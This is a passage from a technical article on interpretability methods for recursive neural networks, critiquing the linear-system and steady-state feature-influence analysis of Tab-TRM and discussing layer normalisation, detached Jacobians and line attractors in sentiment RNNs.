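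That result favours the trained setting, but it fits two different accounts of the network. If the state has settled by the sixth step, the deviance at eight or ten steps should be almost the same, and six wins by a hair. If the state is still moving, the decoder receives answers unlike those it was trained on, and the deviance should rise noticeably. The location of the minimum can't separate these accounts, whereas the size of the rise after six steps could. (The search that chose the design allowed at most six outer steps, so a network trained with more might have done better still.)

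Running the same sweep on the linear variant would better show whether the eigenvalue of 1.44 matters in practice. If features drive the growing mode and the decoder responds to it, two extra steps should more than double the mode's contribution and make the predictions much worse. If the deviance barely changed, the mode would matter little.

For the nonlinear network, Padayachy and colleagues also plot the spectral radius of the linear surrogate at each step. They call the values moderate and take them as a sign of stable refinement within the six steps. This inference is only safe if the surrogates are nearly the same at every step. Consider a system that alternates between

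[[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]].

Each matrix has a spectral radius of 0.5, so repeating either one alone would make every disturbance die out. But their product has an eigenvalue of about 4.5, so some disturbances grow about 4.5-fold every two steps. Multiplying the six fitted matrices together would show what happens over the whole run.

There is independent evidence that a nonlinear recursive network can settle even when its linearisation expands strongly in some directions. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the Tiny Recursive Model, from which Tab-TRM descends, on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. In the version that uses attention, a mechanism that lets each cell's representation draw on the others, the share of puzzles solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5%, and the latent state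 moved much less once a puzzle was solved.

Krishna and colleagues then computed the Jacobian at states along the way. At step 512, for solved puzzles, a small disturbance in the direction the state was already moving shrank to between 0.25 and 0.31 of its size in one step, while a disturbance in the most sensitive direction grew about 27-fold. In the version with attention, the latter disturbance fell to about a tenth of its original size within 16 steps. In a version without attention, it was still almost twice its original size after 16 steps.

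The 27-fold growth is a singular value, so it can't be compared directly with an eigenvalue of 1.44. An eigenvalue of 1.44 does mean lasting growth in a system that applies the same matrix at every step. The Sudoku results are relevant to the original Tab-TRM, where finding an expanding direction in a linearisation would not show that the network's predictions fail to settle.

### The steady-state gain of a growing mode

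Padayachy and colleagues measure each feature's long-run influence by computing (I - A)^-1 B, "assuming the dynamics were to continue indefinitely". But if the linear variant did continue indefinitely, the effect on the latent state of any feature that drove the growing mode would keep increasing and never settle at a long-run value.

The lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* include a similar warning about the final value theorem, a shortcut for calculating such limits in continuous time. In one example, the shortcut would give a final value of zero for a signal that grows without bound.

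The steady-state gain formula finds an unstable fixed point, and any other state moves away from it, as with the eigenvalue of 1.02 in the handwritten-digit network. Along each mode, the finite-horizon gain after T steps is the steady-state gain multiplied by 1 - λ^T. For an eigenvalue of 1.44 and six steps, this factor is 1 - 8.92 = -7.92, so the formula gives a gain for this mode that has the wrong sign and is about eight times too small in magnitude.

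The reversal occurs because the fixed point is unstable. If a feature raises the fixed point, the common starting state lies further below it. The growing mode then carries the state further down, so the feature lowers the state.

The table shows how a constant unit push affects a mode that starts at zero, for the two real eigenvalues with an absolute value of 1.44.

| Outer steps | Eigenvalue 1.44 | Eigenvalue -1.44 |
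|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.44 | -0.44 |
| 3 | 4.51 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 7.50 | -1.35 |
| 5 | 11.80 | 2.95 |
| 6 | 17.99 | -3.24 |
| Steady-state formula | -2.27 | 0.41 |

With an eigenvalue of 1.44, the true effect is positive at every step and reaches 18.0, while the formula gives -2.27. With an eigenvalue of -1.44, the effect changes sign at every step, so the formula's sign happens to be right after an odd number of steps and is wrong after an even number, such as six.

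The growing mode could also belong to a complex pair of eigenvalues, since the spectral radius gives only an absolute value. The factor then depends on how far the pair rotates per step. At 60 degrees, the pair completes a full turn in six steps, so the factor is again -7.9. At 30 degrees, it completes half a turn and the factor is 9.9, so the sign is right but the size is wrong. For most other angles, the sign also depends on how the feature and the readout line up with the rotation.

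The steady-state formula also exaggerates the influence of modes with eigenvalues near 1, which change little over six steps. An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives a six-step gain of 5.85 and a steady-state gain of 100. An eigenvalue of 1.01 gives a six-step gain of 6.15, but the formula returns -100, even though the two modes are nearly identical in the network that makes the predictions. Tab-TRM's design makes such eigenvalues likely, because A is the identity matrix when all the learned weights in the updates are zero, and small weights leave its eigenvalues close to 1.

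### When the sign of a feature's influence changes

A feature usually drives many modes at once, so a reversed sign along one of them need not reverse the total. Suppose that a feature drives two modes, one with an eigenvalue of 0.5 and the other with 1.44. Give the decaying mode a weight of 1 in the output and vary the weight of the growing one. (The weight combines how strongly the feature drives the mode with how strongly the output depends on it.)

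| Weight of the growing mode | Steady-state formula | Effect after six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 3.77 |
| -0.1 | 2.23 | 0.17 |
| -0.2 | 2.45 | -1.63 |
| 1 | -0.27 | 19.96 |

If the feature doesn't drive the growing mode, the formula is almost exactly right. If both weights are positive, the formula keeps the right sign until the growing mode's weight reaches 0.88. But if the weights have opposite signs, a growing-mode weight of -0.11 is enough to make the sign wrong. The formula gets the ranking of features wrong more easily than their signs. A weight of 0.1 on the growing mode nearly doubles a feature's six-step effect, but the formula gives a slight decrease.

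Padayachy and colleagues do not report how strongly each feature drives the growing mode, so the signs in their influence chart are unconfirmed, though nobody has shown them to be wrong. The growing mode may mainly amplify the learned starting state and the offset, which are common to all policies. It would then shift every answer by the same amount and have little to do with the differences between features.

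This would be easy to check with the trained weights. For each feature, one would calculate ℓ·b, where ℓ is the left eigenvector of the growing mode and b is the mode's push from a realistic change in the feature's token, such as the difference between the tokens for two driver ages. Comparing the steady-state result with the six-step result would be even simpler and would cover all modes at once.

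### What the published curves and bars measure

The step responses don't assume an infinite run, because they follow the linear variant over its outer steps. For each feature, Padayachy and colleagues activate only that feature's token and plot the length of the answer vector a. They interpret a larger response as a stronger immediate influence on the predicted rate. Several obstacles make it hard to read the curves this way.

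Because a length has no sign, driver age and vehicle age would have identical curves if they pushed the answer equally hard in opposite directions. The length also gives equal weight to all directions in the answer space, but the decoder may respond strongly to some and hardly at all to others, so a feature could have the tallest curve and still barely affect the price.

Activating one token also doesn't represent a real policy, because every policy has all nine features, and a driver always has some age. In a linear recursion, the other tokens do not alter a feature's contribution, so leaving them out would not affect a comparison between two values of that feature. Comparing a token with zero can mislead, however, because part of the token may be the same for every policy. Suppose a feature has two categories, with tokens (10, 0) and (10, 1). The tokens have lengths of 10 and about 10.05,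 and both could produce tall curves, but switching a policy from one category to the other changes its token by only (0, 1). The 10 is the same for both categories and acts as an additional offset.

A feature's curve also depends on which of its values the analyst activates. Driver age has a different token for every age, and region has one for each category. During training, Padayachy and colleagues use a penalty to shrink the embeddings of rare categories towards zero. A rare category may therefore have a short token and a low curve even if moving a policy into it from a common category would change the price considerably.

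It also matters whether the curves include the starting state and the offset, which the published description does not specify. If they do, a feature that pushes against the offset makes the answer vector shorter and could appear weaker than a feature that did nothing.

The steady-state bars get their signs from projecting each feature's effect onto the mean answer direction. Padayachy and colleagues read a positive bar as an increase in the predicted claim frequency. This holds only if moving the answer along that direction raises the decoder's output, which training does not ensure. It may not, because the decoder has to respond to differences between policies, and the mean answer vector contains whatever they have in common, including the offset.

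A bar can have the wrong sign, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the mean answer direction is (1, 0), and the log of the predicted frequency changes by -0.2 for each unit of the first coordinate and by 1 for each unit of the second. A feature that moves the answer by (1, 0) gets a bar of 1 but lowers the log-prediction by 0.2. Another feature that moves it by (-0.5, 1) gets a bar of -0.5 but raises the log-prediction by 1.1. The growing mode does not cause these errors, which could also occur in a stable system.

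The bars also can't show the shape of an effect. Even without the other problems, a single bar for driver age would hide the difference between the effects of ageing from 20 to 30 and from 50 to 60, because the encoder is nonlinear.

### Measuring a feature's effect after six steps

A better calculation starts with a specific change to a specific policy. If feature j changes from x to x', the derivation of A and B gives the change in the answer after six outer steps:

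Δa = G_j (e_j(x') - e_j(x)),

where e_j(x) is the token for the value x, G_j consists of the answer rows of (I + A + ... + A^5) B_j, and B_j is the feature's own block of the input matrix. This step needs no stability condition, since it never assumes that the state settles.

The gradient ∇f(a) of the decoder f lists how fast the log-prediction rises with each coordinate of the answer. For a small change,

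change in log-prediction ≈ ∇f(a(6)) · Δa.

Exponentiating this number gives the factor by which the predicted frequency changes. The gradient differs between policies, so each policy needs its own calculation.

The single-number version of Tab-TRM from the derivation of A and B can serve as an example. It had

A = [[0.94, 0.05], [0.35, 0.125]] and B = [[0.7], [1.75]].

The system's eigenvalues are about 0.96 and 0.10, so it is stable. The gain of the answer is 4.18 after six steps and 20 in the steady state. If the encoder gives a 30-year-old driver a token of 0.3 and a 50-year-old a token of 0.2, and the decoder's slope is 0.5, then changing the age from 30 to 50 lowers the answer by 0.418 and the log-prediction by 0.209, which reduces the predicted claim frequency by 19%. The steady-state gain would suggest a reduction of 63%. It has the right sign and the system is stable, but someone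 relying on it would expect the price to fall more than three times as much as it does.

The gradient is only a local approximation, so it may be inaccurate for a change of 20 years. Changing the feature and rerunning the network avoids this problem. In the linear variant, rerunning the decoder on a(6) + Δa gives the exact new prediction. Rerunning everything from the encoder onwards also reveals mistakes in the algebra, such as a transposed weight block or a missing inner step. If the full rerun and the linear calculation give different latent states, the derivation is wrong or the recursion contains an operation that A and B leave out.

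One can compare features measured in different units by replacing each policy's value for a feature with that of another randomly chosen policy. The average absolute change in the log-prediction ranks the features, and the distribution of signed changes shows whether a feature consistently moves the prediction in one direction. Some replacements will create unrealistic combinations, such as a very young driver with the lowest possible bonus-malus score, which takes years of claim-free driving to reach. Drawing replacements from otherwise similar policies would reduce this problem.

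The six-step gain shows how the effect builds up from step to step and which modes carry it. Rerunning the network from the encoder to the price shows neither, but it confirms the total effect that the explanation has to account for. A rerun also doesn't require a transition matrix and works just as well for the original, nonlinear Tab-TRM.

### Comparison with the local coefficients

Padayachy and colleagues publish two other kinds of feature attribution, both for the nonlinear network. One uses the decoder's gradient, as the six-step calculation does, but multiplies it directly by each feature's embedding. This skips the recursion, although the network passes the embedding through the feature's input weights and the updates of z and a before it affects the answer.

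Reordering the 28 numbers in every region's embedding, and the corresponding weights to match, leaves the network's predictions unchanged. But it changes the product of the decoder's gradient and the region's embedding, because the gradient keeps its old order. The attribution therefore depends on an arbitrary ordering that has no bearing on the price. The same objection applies to the paper's measure of alignment, the cosine similarity between each feature's embedding and the answer.

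By these two measures, bonus-malus and driver age are the most influential numerical features, and region and vehicle brand are the most influential categorical ones. Padayachy and colleagues point out that this ranking agrees with experience in European motor pricing. The ranking may well be correct, but its plausibility is weak evidence for the method, since the same network with reordered embeddings could produce a different ranking.

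The local coefficients are more trustworthy. They are derivatives of the log-prediction with respect to the scaled inputs, so they measure the effect of a small input change through the encoder, all six outer steps and the decoder. Padayachy and colleagues average them over 512 test policies and, for numerical features, also within each bin of the encoder. They find that the predicted claim frequency falls with driver age until middle age and then flattens, and that the effect of bonus-malus on the log-prediction is nearly linear. A single steady-state bar could not show this difference in shape.

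In the linear variant, the chain rule, which multiplies the derivatives of successive operations, connects the local coefficients to the six-step gain:

∂ log μ / ∂x_j = ∇f(a(6)) · G_j (de_j/dx_j).

Here μ is the predicted number of claims, x_j is a numerical feature, and de_j/dx_j is the rate at which the feature's token changes with its value. The local coefficient is the six-step calculation for a very small change in the feature. Computing it for the linear variant and comparing its sign with the published bar's would test the steady-state reading directly. The published coefficients can't provide this test because they belong to the nonlinear network, which may use its features differently.

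Averaging the local coefficients over all policies mixes the steep part of the age curve with the flat part, so the curves by bin are more useful than the overall means. The units also matter, because the encoder squashes each numerical feature with the function z/√(1 + (z/3)^2), where z is the scaled distance from the median. The slope of this function is 1 at the median but only about 0.35 at z = 3. If the published derivatives refer to the squashed values, a coefficient at the edge of the age range corresponds to about a third of the effect per year that a coefficient of the same size has at the median.

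Measuring the influence of a categorical feature, such as a car's brand, requires replacing one category with another and rerunning the network. A derivative with respect to brand has no practical meaning, because a car's brand can't change by a small amount.

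## Layer normalisation and why it makes the readings approximate

The matrices A and B describe the linear variant of Tab-TRM exactly only if its recursion contains no layer normalisation, but the update rules that Padayachy and colleagues publish include it. Before each update of the reasoning state z, the network normalises the vector it will multiply by its weights, so removing GELU does not make the network linear.

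For a vector x of d numbers, layer normalisation is

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (Px / s(x)) + β, with s(x) = √(|Px|²/d + ε).

The centring projection P subtracts the vector's mean from every entry. The spread s is the standard deviation of the entries, apart from a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. The vectors γ and β are learned, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* that, apart from the division by s, layer normalisation is a linear map plus a constant. All the nonlinearity comes from s, because s depends on x.

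### The derivative

Suppose that x changes by a small vector v, and leave γ and β aside for the moment. The change affects Px/s in two ways. The numerator changes by Pv, which adds Pv/s to the output. The spread changes by (Px)·v/(d s), which rescales everything that was already there. Together they give the derivative

J(x) = (1/s) (P - Px(Px)^T / (d s²)),

where (Px)^T is the transpose of Px. The learned weights γ then multiply each row, and β drops out. The same result is easier to interpret in this form:

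change in output = Pv/s - (relative change in s) × (current output).

In *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, Buehlmaier (2026) derives several consequences of layer normalisation for networks that apply one block of weights repeatedly. With ε at zero, multiplying x by any positive number α leaves the output unchanged, so (10, 20, 30) and (1, 2, 3) normalise to the same vector. Differentiating LN(αx) = LN(x) with respect to x gives J(αx) = J(x)/α. Making the input ten times as large therefore makes the output a tenth as sensitive to an input change of a given size. J also cannot stretch any change by more than the largest absolute entry of γ divided by s.

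Adding the same number to every entry of x has no first-order effect, because P removes it. Stretching x has no first-order effect either, as differentiating LN(αx) = LN(x) with respect to α shows. The first result holds for any ε, but the second is exact only when ε is zero. If ε is 0.001, the default in Keras, stretching (1, 2, 3) has 0.15% of the effect it would have with s held constant. The correction becomes large only when the standard deviation of the entries falls to around 0.03.

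Buehlmaier also tested how well the inverse relation between sensitivity and spread holds for a whole transformer block, which contains two normalisations with other operations in between. Shrinking the block's input to as little as 0.3% of its original size raised the block's largest singular value from 0.24 to 981, but the product of this value and the smallest spread of any token stayed between 2.2 and 4.2. When only the latent state shrank and the external input kept its size, the singular value levelled off near 4, because the external input alone kept the spread at about 0.8. The nine feature tokens probably have a similar effect in Tab-TRM, since they enter the same normalisation as z.

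### Freezing the spread can reverse a sign

A common way to get a linear system from a network with layer normalisation is to run it once, record each spread, and treat the recorded values as constants. The 2024 paper *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* lists several studies of language models that do this. Frozen normalisation reproduces the output of the recorded run exactly, but its derivative is P/s, which leaves out the change in the spread.

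For x = (1, 2, 3), with ε = 0 and no learned weights, the mean is 2, so Px = (-1, 0, 1) and the standard deviation is √(2/3) ≈ 0.816. The table shows the effect of increasing the third entry.

| | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 2, 3) | -1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Rate of change, frozen | -0.41 | -0.41 | 0.82 |
| Rate of change, true | 0.20 | -0.41 | 0.20 |
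| Output at (1, 2, 4), frozen prediction | -1.63 | -0.41 | 2.04 |
| Output at (1, 2, 4), prediction from the true derivative | -1.02 | -0.41 | 1.43 |
| Output at (1, 2, 4), actual | -1.07 | -0.27 | 1.34 |

Raising the third entry raises the mean, which leaves the first entry further below it. Frozen normalisation includes only this effect, which lowers the first output at a rate of 0.41. But the third entry was already the highest, so raising it also widens the spread, at a relative rate of 0.5. A wider spread pulls every output towards zero, which raises the first one at a rate of 0.5 × 1.22 = 0.61. The first output therefore rises at a net rate of 0.20. If a network's prediction rose with the first output, frozen normalisation would show this feature lowering the prediction when it actually raises it.

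The error is the current normalised output multiplied by the relative change in the spread, so freezing is accurate to first order for changes that leave the spread the same. A random change to a long vector barely changes the spread, because with 308 entries only about 1/307 of the change's squared length lies along Px on average. Features are not random changes, because a token that is already part of x contributes to Px, and making it larger usually widens the spread.

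### Two statements about Tab-TRM

Padayachy and colleagues give two reasons why their linear system should still be useful with normalisation enabled, and neither holds up well.

The first is that the recursion is then a linear map followed by normalisation, which they call "piecewise-linear", so that the linear system remains a close local approximation. A piecewise-linear function divides its input space into regions and applies one fixed linear map, plus a constant, in each. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is an example, because its slope changes only at zero. The derivative of layer normalisation changes everywhere, since it halves whenever the input doubles. The first output above responds to the third entry at a rate of 0.20 at (1, 2, 3) and 0.11 at (1, 2, 4), and the rate falls smoothly in between. (Vectors of two numbers are an exception. With ε at zero, their normalised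 version is always (1, -1) or (-1, 1), so it really is constant in pieces.)

The order of operations also differs from this description. In the published equations, the network normalises first, then applies the linear map and adds the result to the old, unnormalised z. This lets z grow, whereas normalising last would keep its length nearly fixed.

The local linear approximation of a smooth function is its Jacobian. The matrix A built from the raw weights leaves out layer normalisation, so it equals neither the Jacobian nor the version of it with normalisation frozen. In the frozen version, the weights in W_zz act on entries that have been centred, multiplied by γ and divided by s, so A must include all three operations.

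The division alone can change the eigenvalues considerably. If W_zz has an eigenvalue of 0.13, and we ignore the centring, γ and the connections through the answer, three inner updates without normalisation multiply the corresponding mode by 1.13³ = 1.44. With a frozen spread of 0.5, they multiply it by 1.26³ = 2.00, and with a spread of 2, by 1.065³ = 1.21. The same weights give a different growth rate for each spread, and the spread can differ between policies and between steps.

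The second reason is that layer normalisation "preserves linear directions while normalizing the scale". This is true only in the sense that x and 2x have the same output. Normalisation can change a vector's direction because it subtracts the mean. For example, the angle between (1, 2, 3) and its normalised version is 68 degrees. Learned weights that differ between entries can change the direction further.

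Feature influence depends on the direction of a change, and normalisation doesn't preserve that either. In the example, the frozen effect of raising the third entry points along (-1, -1, 2), while the true effect points along (1, -2, 1), 60 degrees away. A feature that pushes a vector further along its current direction has no first-order effect on the normalised output, however large the push, but a method that relied on preserved directions would give it a large influence.

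### One spread for eleven tokens

For the inner updates, Padayachy and colleagues join the answer, the reasoning state and the nine feature tokens into one vector of 308 numbers and normalise it. This divides all eleven tokens by the same spread, so changing one feature changes the weight of all the other tokens.

Suppose that every token has a mean of zero and the same length. If one feature's token doubles in length, its sum of squares rises from 1 unit to 4, and the total across all tokens rises from 11 to 14. The spread grows by a factor of √(14/11) = 1.13, so every other token's contribution to the update falls by 11%. The effect of region on the reasoning state would therefore depend on the driver's age, even in the variant with no GELU.

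With normalisation on, the linear variant is therefore no longer additive before the decoder, and the recursion can produce some of the interactions between features. If Padayachy and colleagues trained the linear variant with normalisation on, the recursion may contribute more to its accuracy than the algebra without normalisation implies. But a single influence bar per feature would then be harder to justify, because a feature's effect on the answer would differ from policy to policy.

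(It is less clear what the normalisation before each update of a covers. The equation applies it to the whole sequence of tokens without joining them first. By default, Keras would normalise each token separately, and the features would then affect a only through z. If the tokens shared a spread here too, every feature would also affect the update of a directly.)

Normalisation also limits how fast z can grow. The length of Px/s is never more than √d, which is 17.5 for 308 entries. Each correction to z is a fixed matrix times this normalised vector, plus an offset, so its length can't exceed a bound M that depends only on the weights. After 18 inner updates, z has moved by at most 18M. If the recursion runs for ever, z can still grow without limit, but at most in proportion to the number of updates. It can't keep growing by a factor of 1.44 per outer step, because that would need ever larger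 corrections.

For example, suppose a state has length 1 and its first correction has length 0.44 in the same direction. If every correction is proportional to the state, the state reaches 1.44^6 = 8.9 after six steps. If the corrections stay at 0.44, it reaches 3.6. In a normalised recursion, the corrections may grow almost in proportion to z while z is small compared with the feature tokens, because z then has little influence on the spread. As z comes to dominate the vector, constant corrections become the better description. Six outer steps may be too few for z to dominate, so the bound alone doesn't show that a growth factor of 1.44 per step describes the actual run poorly.

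Buehlmaier proves a stronger result for networks that keep only a fraction ρ of the previous state at each step. If the corrections are bounded by M and ρ is below 1, the state stays bounded and a fixed point exists. The bound on the state, M/(1 - ρ), grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. Tab-TRM keeps the whole previous state, so this result doesn't guarantee that its state stays bounded or that a fixed point exists.

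### Whether normalisation was on

Padayachy and colleagues do not say whether normalisation was on for the published eigenvalues, step responses and steady-state bars. They describe both settings when they introduce the linear variant, and they discuss the diagnostics conditionally, for the case "when LayerNorm is enabled". The only change they mention in the trained variant is that they removed the nonlinear activations from the update networks, leaving the encoder and decoder unchanged. Taken literally, this suggests that normalisation stayed on, but the evidence is weak.

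If normalisation was on, the eigenvalue of 1.44 is a property of the weight matrices, not the growth rate of anything in the network. The six-step gain calculated from A and B would also be approximate.

Someone with the trained weights could settle the question by testing for additivity. They would change a policy's driver age alone, its region alone, and then both together, recording the change in the final answer vector each time. In an exactly linear recursion, the third change equals the sum of the first two, up to rounding error. A larger difference would mean that the recursion contains something nonlinear, and with GELU removed, normalisation is the obvious candidate.

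If layer normalisation was on, multiplying the true Jacobians of the six outer steps along a policy's own run would still give the exact effect of a very small change in a feature.

### A matrix that rebuilds a language model's output

Golden takes freezing much further in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), which covers models from six families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. These models contain three kinds of nonlinear operation, and Golden freezes part of each one at the values it takes for a particular input text:

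- In normalisation, the spread becomes a constant. (The models use a variant called RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean.)
- In an activation function such as Swish, which computes x × sigmoid(x), the sigmoid factor becomes a constant and x remains a variable.
- In attention, the weights that determine how much each word draws on the others become constants.

The frozen network is a chain of matrix multiplications. Golden calculates its Jacobian and calls it the detached Jacobian. It contains one matrix for each input token, and multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the model's output vector, with a relative error of about 10^-6, or 10^-3 with less precise 16-bit arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian, multiplied by the same embeddings, does not reproduce the output.

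The detached Jacobian can reproduce the output exactly and still misdescribe how the output responds to a change in the input. In the example of (1, 2, 3), multiplying the frozen matrix P/s by x gives (-1.22, 0, 1.22), which is exactly the output, while multiplying the true derivative by x gives zero. But the true derivative correctly predicts that the first output rises with the third entry, and the frozen matrix gets the sign wrong.

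Freezing an activation function can cause the same error. At x = -2 the sigmoid factor is 0.119, so Swish outputs -0.238. Using the frozen factor as the slope reproduces this output exactly, but the true slope is -0.091. Raising x to -1.9 lowers the output to -0.247, whereas the frozen slope predicts a rise to -0.226.

The low reconstruction error is a good check that the detachment was done correctly, but it doesn't show how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. For any nonzero input x and output y, infinitely many matrices M satisfy Mx = y, including y x^T/|x|², which can be computed from x and y alone. These matrices imply different outputs if x changes. The detached Jacobian is more meaningful than most of them because it follows the model's own operations. It shows how the contributions of different tokens added up, given the spreads, gates and attention weights of that run,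 but not how a different input would have changed those values.

For this reason the detached Jacobian also holds only at one input. Golden says it is extremely different a short distance away and that the model is "not piecewise linear". In a network made only of ReLUs and matrices, the same matrix would apply until some unit crossed zero. Golden argues that nearby points matter less for language models, because their inputs are always whole tokens and never points between them. This is reasonable for explaining one prediction, but it doesn't help with the influence of a word, because replacing the word produces a new input with its own spreads, gates and attention weights.

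Golden reports a small experiment in which the detached Jacobian changes what a model writes. The Jacobian from an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" steered other texts towards the bridge. For instance, Qwen 3 continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The Jacobian evidently carries information about the concept, but Golden presents only three such examples, as pilot results. They do not test whether the Jacobian predicts the effect of changing the original input.

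### How large the errors are in trained networks

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares frozen estimates with actual direct effects for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Each head adds its own vector to the model's internal state. The frozen estimate of a head's contribution passes this vector through the final normalisation using the recorded spread. The actual direct effect is the change in the score of the correct next word when the vector is subtracted and the state is normalised again. Over 1,000 text sequences, the two differed by 49% of the average effect.

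That figure is for removing a whole component at the last normalisation, so it doesn't apply directly to a small change in driver age that passes through 18 inner updates. The error there could be smaller because the change is smaller, or larger because errors can build up from one update to the next. The figure is still evidence that freezing a single normalisation can cause a large error in a trained model.

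The spread can also carry information that the network uses. Kamoda and colleagues found that the spread in GPT-2's first layer acts much like an if-then condition on a word's position, and that normalisation causes the high attention to the first token. Replacing the spread with a typical value would remove this condition.

*The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) provides more evidence. It examines the normalisation of queries and keys, the vectors that a transformer compares to set its attention weights. The researchers trained a small language model twice, computing its output the same way both times, but in one run they treated the denominator for the queries as a constant when calculating derivatives. This raised the test loss by 0.060 nats per token, or about 6% in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model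 predicts text. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) had already concluded that the derivatives of the mean and variance contribute more to the benefits of layer normalisation than the normalisation of the outputs does.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why the damage is easy to miss. For a single token, freezing adds an error along the token's own query, which changes only the query's length, and normalisation removes that change. But all tokens share the same weight matrix, so the error from one token changes the direction of other tokens' queries. By the end of training, the part of the error that changes direction was about half as large as the true gradient. When they added a learned scale after the normalisation, this part of the error remained about as large, but the loss gap shrank to 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. A network can train well on derivatives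 that are quite wrong, so good performance doesn't validate them as measures of influence.

Another option is to remove the normalisation from the network. Baroni and colleagues replaced each spread in GPT-2 with a fixed average, one layer at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement. On held-out text, the resulting models had a loss 0.014 to 0.067 higher than models that had the same extra training but kept normalisation. With the normalisation removed, estimating each head's direct effect by holding the spread fixed gives an exact result. Replacing every spread at once, without retraining in between, ruined the model, so using a fixed average can badly damage a network that was trained with normalisation.

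A different approximation uses the true derivative to predict what happens when part of a model's internal state is swapped for the state from another text. Removing normalisation left its errors about as large as before, probably because attention and the activation functions are nonlinear too. The linear variant of Tab-TRM has neither in its recursion, so training it with and without normalisation would show how much accuracy the model loses when A and B are exact.

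## Sentiment classifiers: the influence of a word through a slow mode

Tab-TRM holds its nine features constant while it refines a price, but a network that reads a review takes in a new word at every step. Each word enters once, so its influence is an impulse response, measured by how much of the word's effect remains when the review ends. Maheswaranathan and colleagues worked this out in 2019 for networks that classify reviews as positive or negative, in an early and unusually complete example of reading input influence from a linearised language network. A follow-up a year later found words, such as "not", whose influence the method misses.

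### Finding the fixed points

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four types of recurrent network on each of three datasets: 500,000 reviews from Yelp, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The simplest type, the vanilla RNN, multiplies the state and the input by matrices and squashes the result. The LSTM, the GRU and the Update Gate RNN also have gates, which control how much of the old state to keep at each step. A linear readout with weights w turns the final state into a score, whose sign decides the label.

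The usual way of finding fixed points comes from *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012). It defines a number q that measures how fast the state is moving, and uses an optimiser to adjust the state to minimise q. The search runs many times, starting from different states that the network visits during its task. A state where q is tiny but not zero is called a slow point.

Sussillo and Barak show that linearisation is also useful at slow points, provided that, for a displacement from the point, the linear term of the update is larger than both the movement at the point itself and the quadratic term. A fixed point has no movement, so any small enough displacement meets both conditions. At a slow point, the displacement must be large enough for the linear term to outweigh the movement and small enough for the quadratic term not to matter, which leaves a ring-shaped region where the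 linear system is a good description. Golub and Sussillo (2018) released *FixedPointFinder*, a public toolbox for finding these points.

For the sentiment networks, with N latent numbers and a zero vector in place of a word,

q = |h - F(h, 0)|² / N.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues kept every point with q below 10^-8 and found about 500 of them for each type of network. At this threshold, each latent number changes by at most about 0.0001 per step on average. Even if the drift always went the same way, it would add up to less than 0.02 over the 175 words of an average Yelp review. That is small for a GRU, whose latent numbers lie between -1 and 1, so the points can be treated as fixed for about the length of a review.

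The zero vector is a sensible choice of input because the average word vector is almost zero. Linearising around the average word vector gave similar results.

### A line of fixed points

The main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp. Across 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions account for about 90% of the variation in its states. The fixed points lie along a curve, and the main direction of the curve aligns with the readout weights. When the researchers started the network from a state it had visited and gave it no further input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

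Researchers call such a curve a line attractor. The state returns to the line when pushed off it, but stays at its new position when moved along it. Its position along the line can therefore serve as a running score. Words like "amazing" move the state towards one end, words like "horrible" move it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it.

A curve of fixed points has direct consequences for the eigenvalues. Let h*(θ) be the fixed point at position θ along the curve. Since F(h*(θ), 0) = h*(θ) at every position, differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives

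J_rec v = v, where v = dh*/dθ.

The vector v, which points along the curve, is a right eigenvector of the Jacobian with eigenvalue exactly 1. Maheswaranathan and colleagues list four predictions of the line attractor hypothesis and confirm all of them. Two of these, a mode that barely decays and a right eigenvector that points along the line, must hold if the fixed points form a curve, so confirming them is mostly a check on the fixed-point search. It's more informative that nearly all the other modes decay quickly and that the left eigenvectors separate positive words from negative ones, since neither follows from the curve.

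In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode has a time constant of about 1,000 tokens (roughly words). The next two have time constants of about 100, and the rest are faster. The slowest mode's eigenvalue is slightly below 1 because the points are only approximately fixed.

### From a word to the prediction

If x is the vector for a word, the linearised network changes its score k steps later by the sum, over all modes, of

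λ^k × (w·r) × (ℓ·J_inp x).

This is the mode formula for a general linear system, with the word's immediate effect on the state, J_inp x, as the push. The researchers call ℓ·J_inp x the input projection.

By the end of a 175-word review, the slowest mode retains e^(-175/1000), or 84%, of the first word's initial effect. The next two retain 17%, and a mode with a time constant of 10 retains practically nothing. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore keep only the slowest mode and set its eigenvalue to 1. A word's influence is then a single number, (w·r)(ℓ·J_inp x), wherever the word occurs.

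They used a bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order, to choose 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. They then calculated the input projection for each word. The average projection was close to zero for neutral words and had opposite signs for positive and negative ones.

The pattern held across all the fixed points. This matters because if the projection depended on the position along the line, "great" would count differently in a glowing review than in a scathing one, and no single list of word influences could describe the network.

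These are averages over words that another classifier had marked as clear cases, so they don't show how accurate the formula is for an individual word. One could test that by deleting a word from a real review, rerunning the network, and comparing the change in the score with the formula's prediction.

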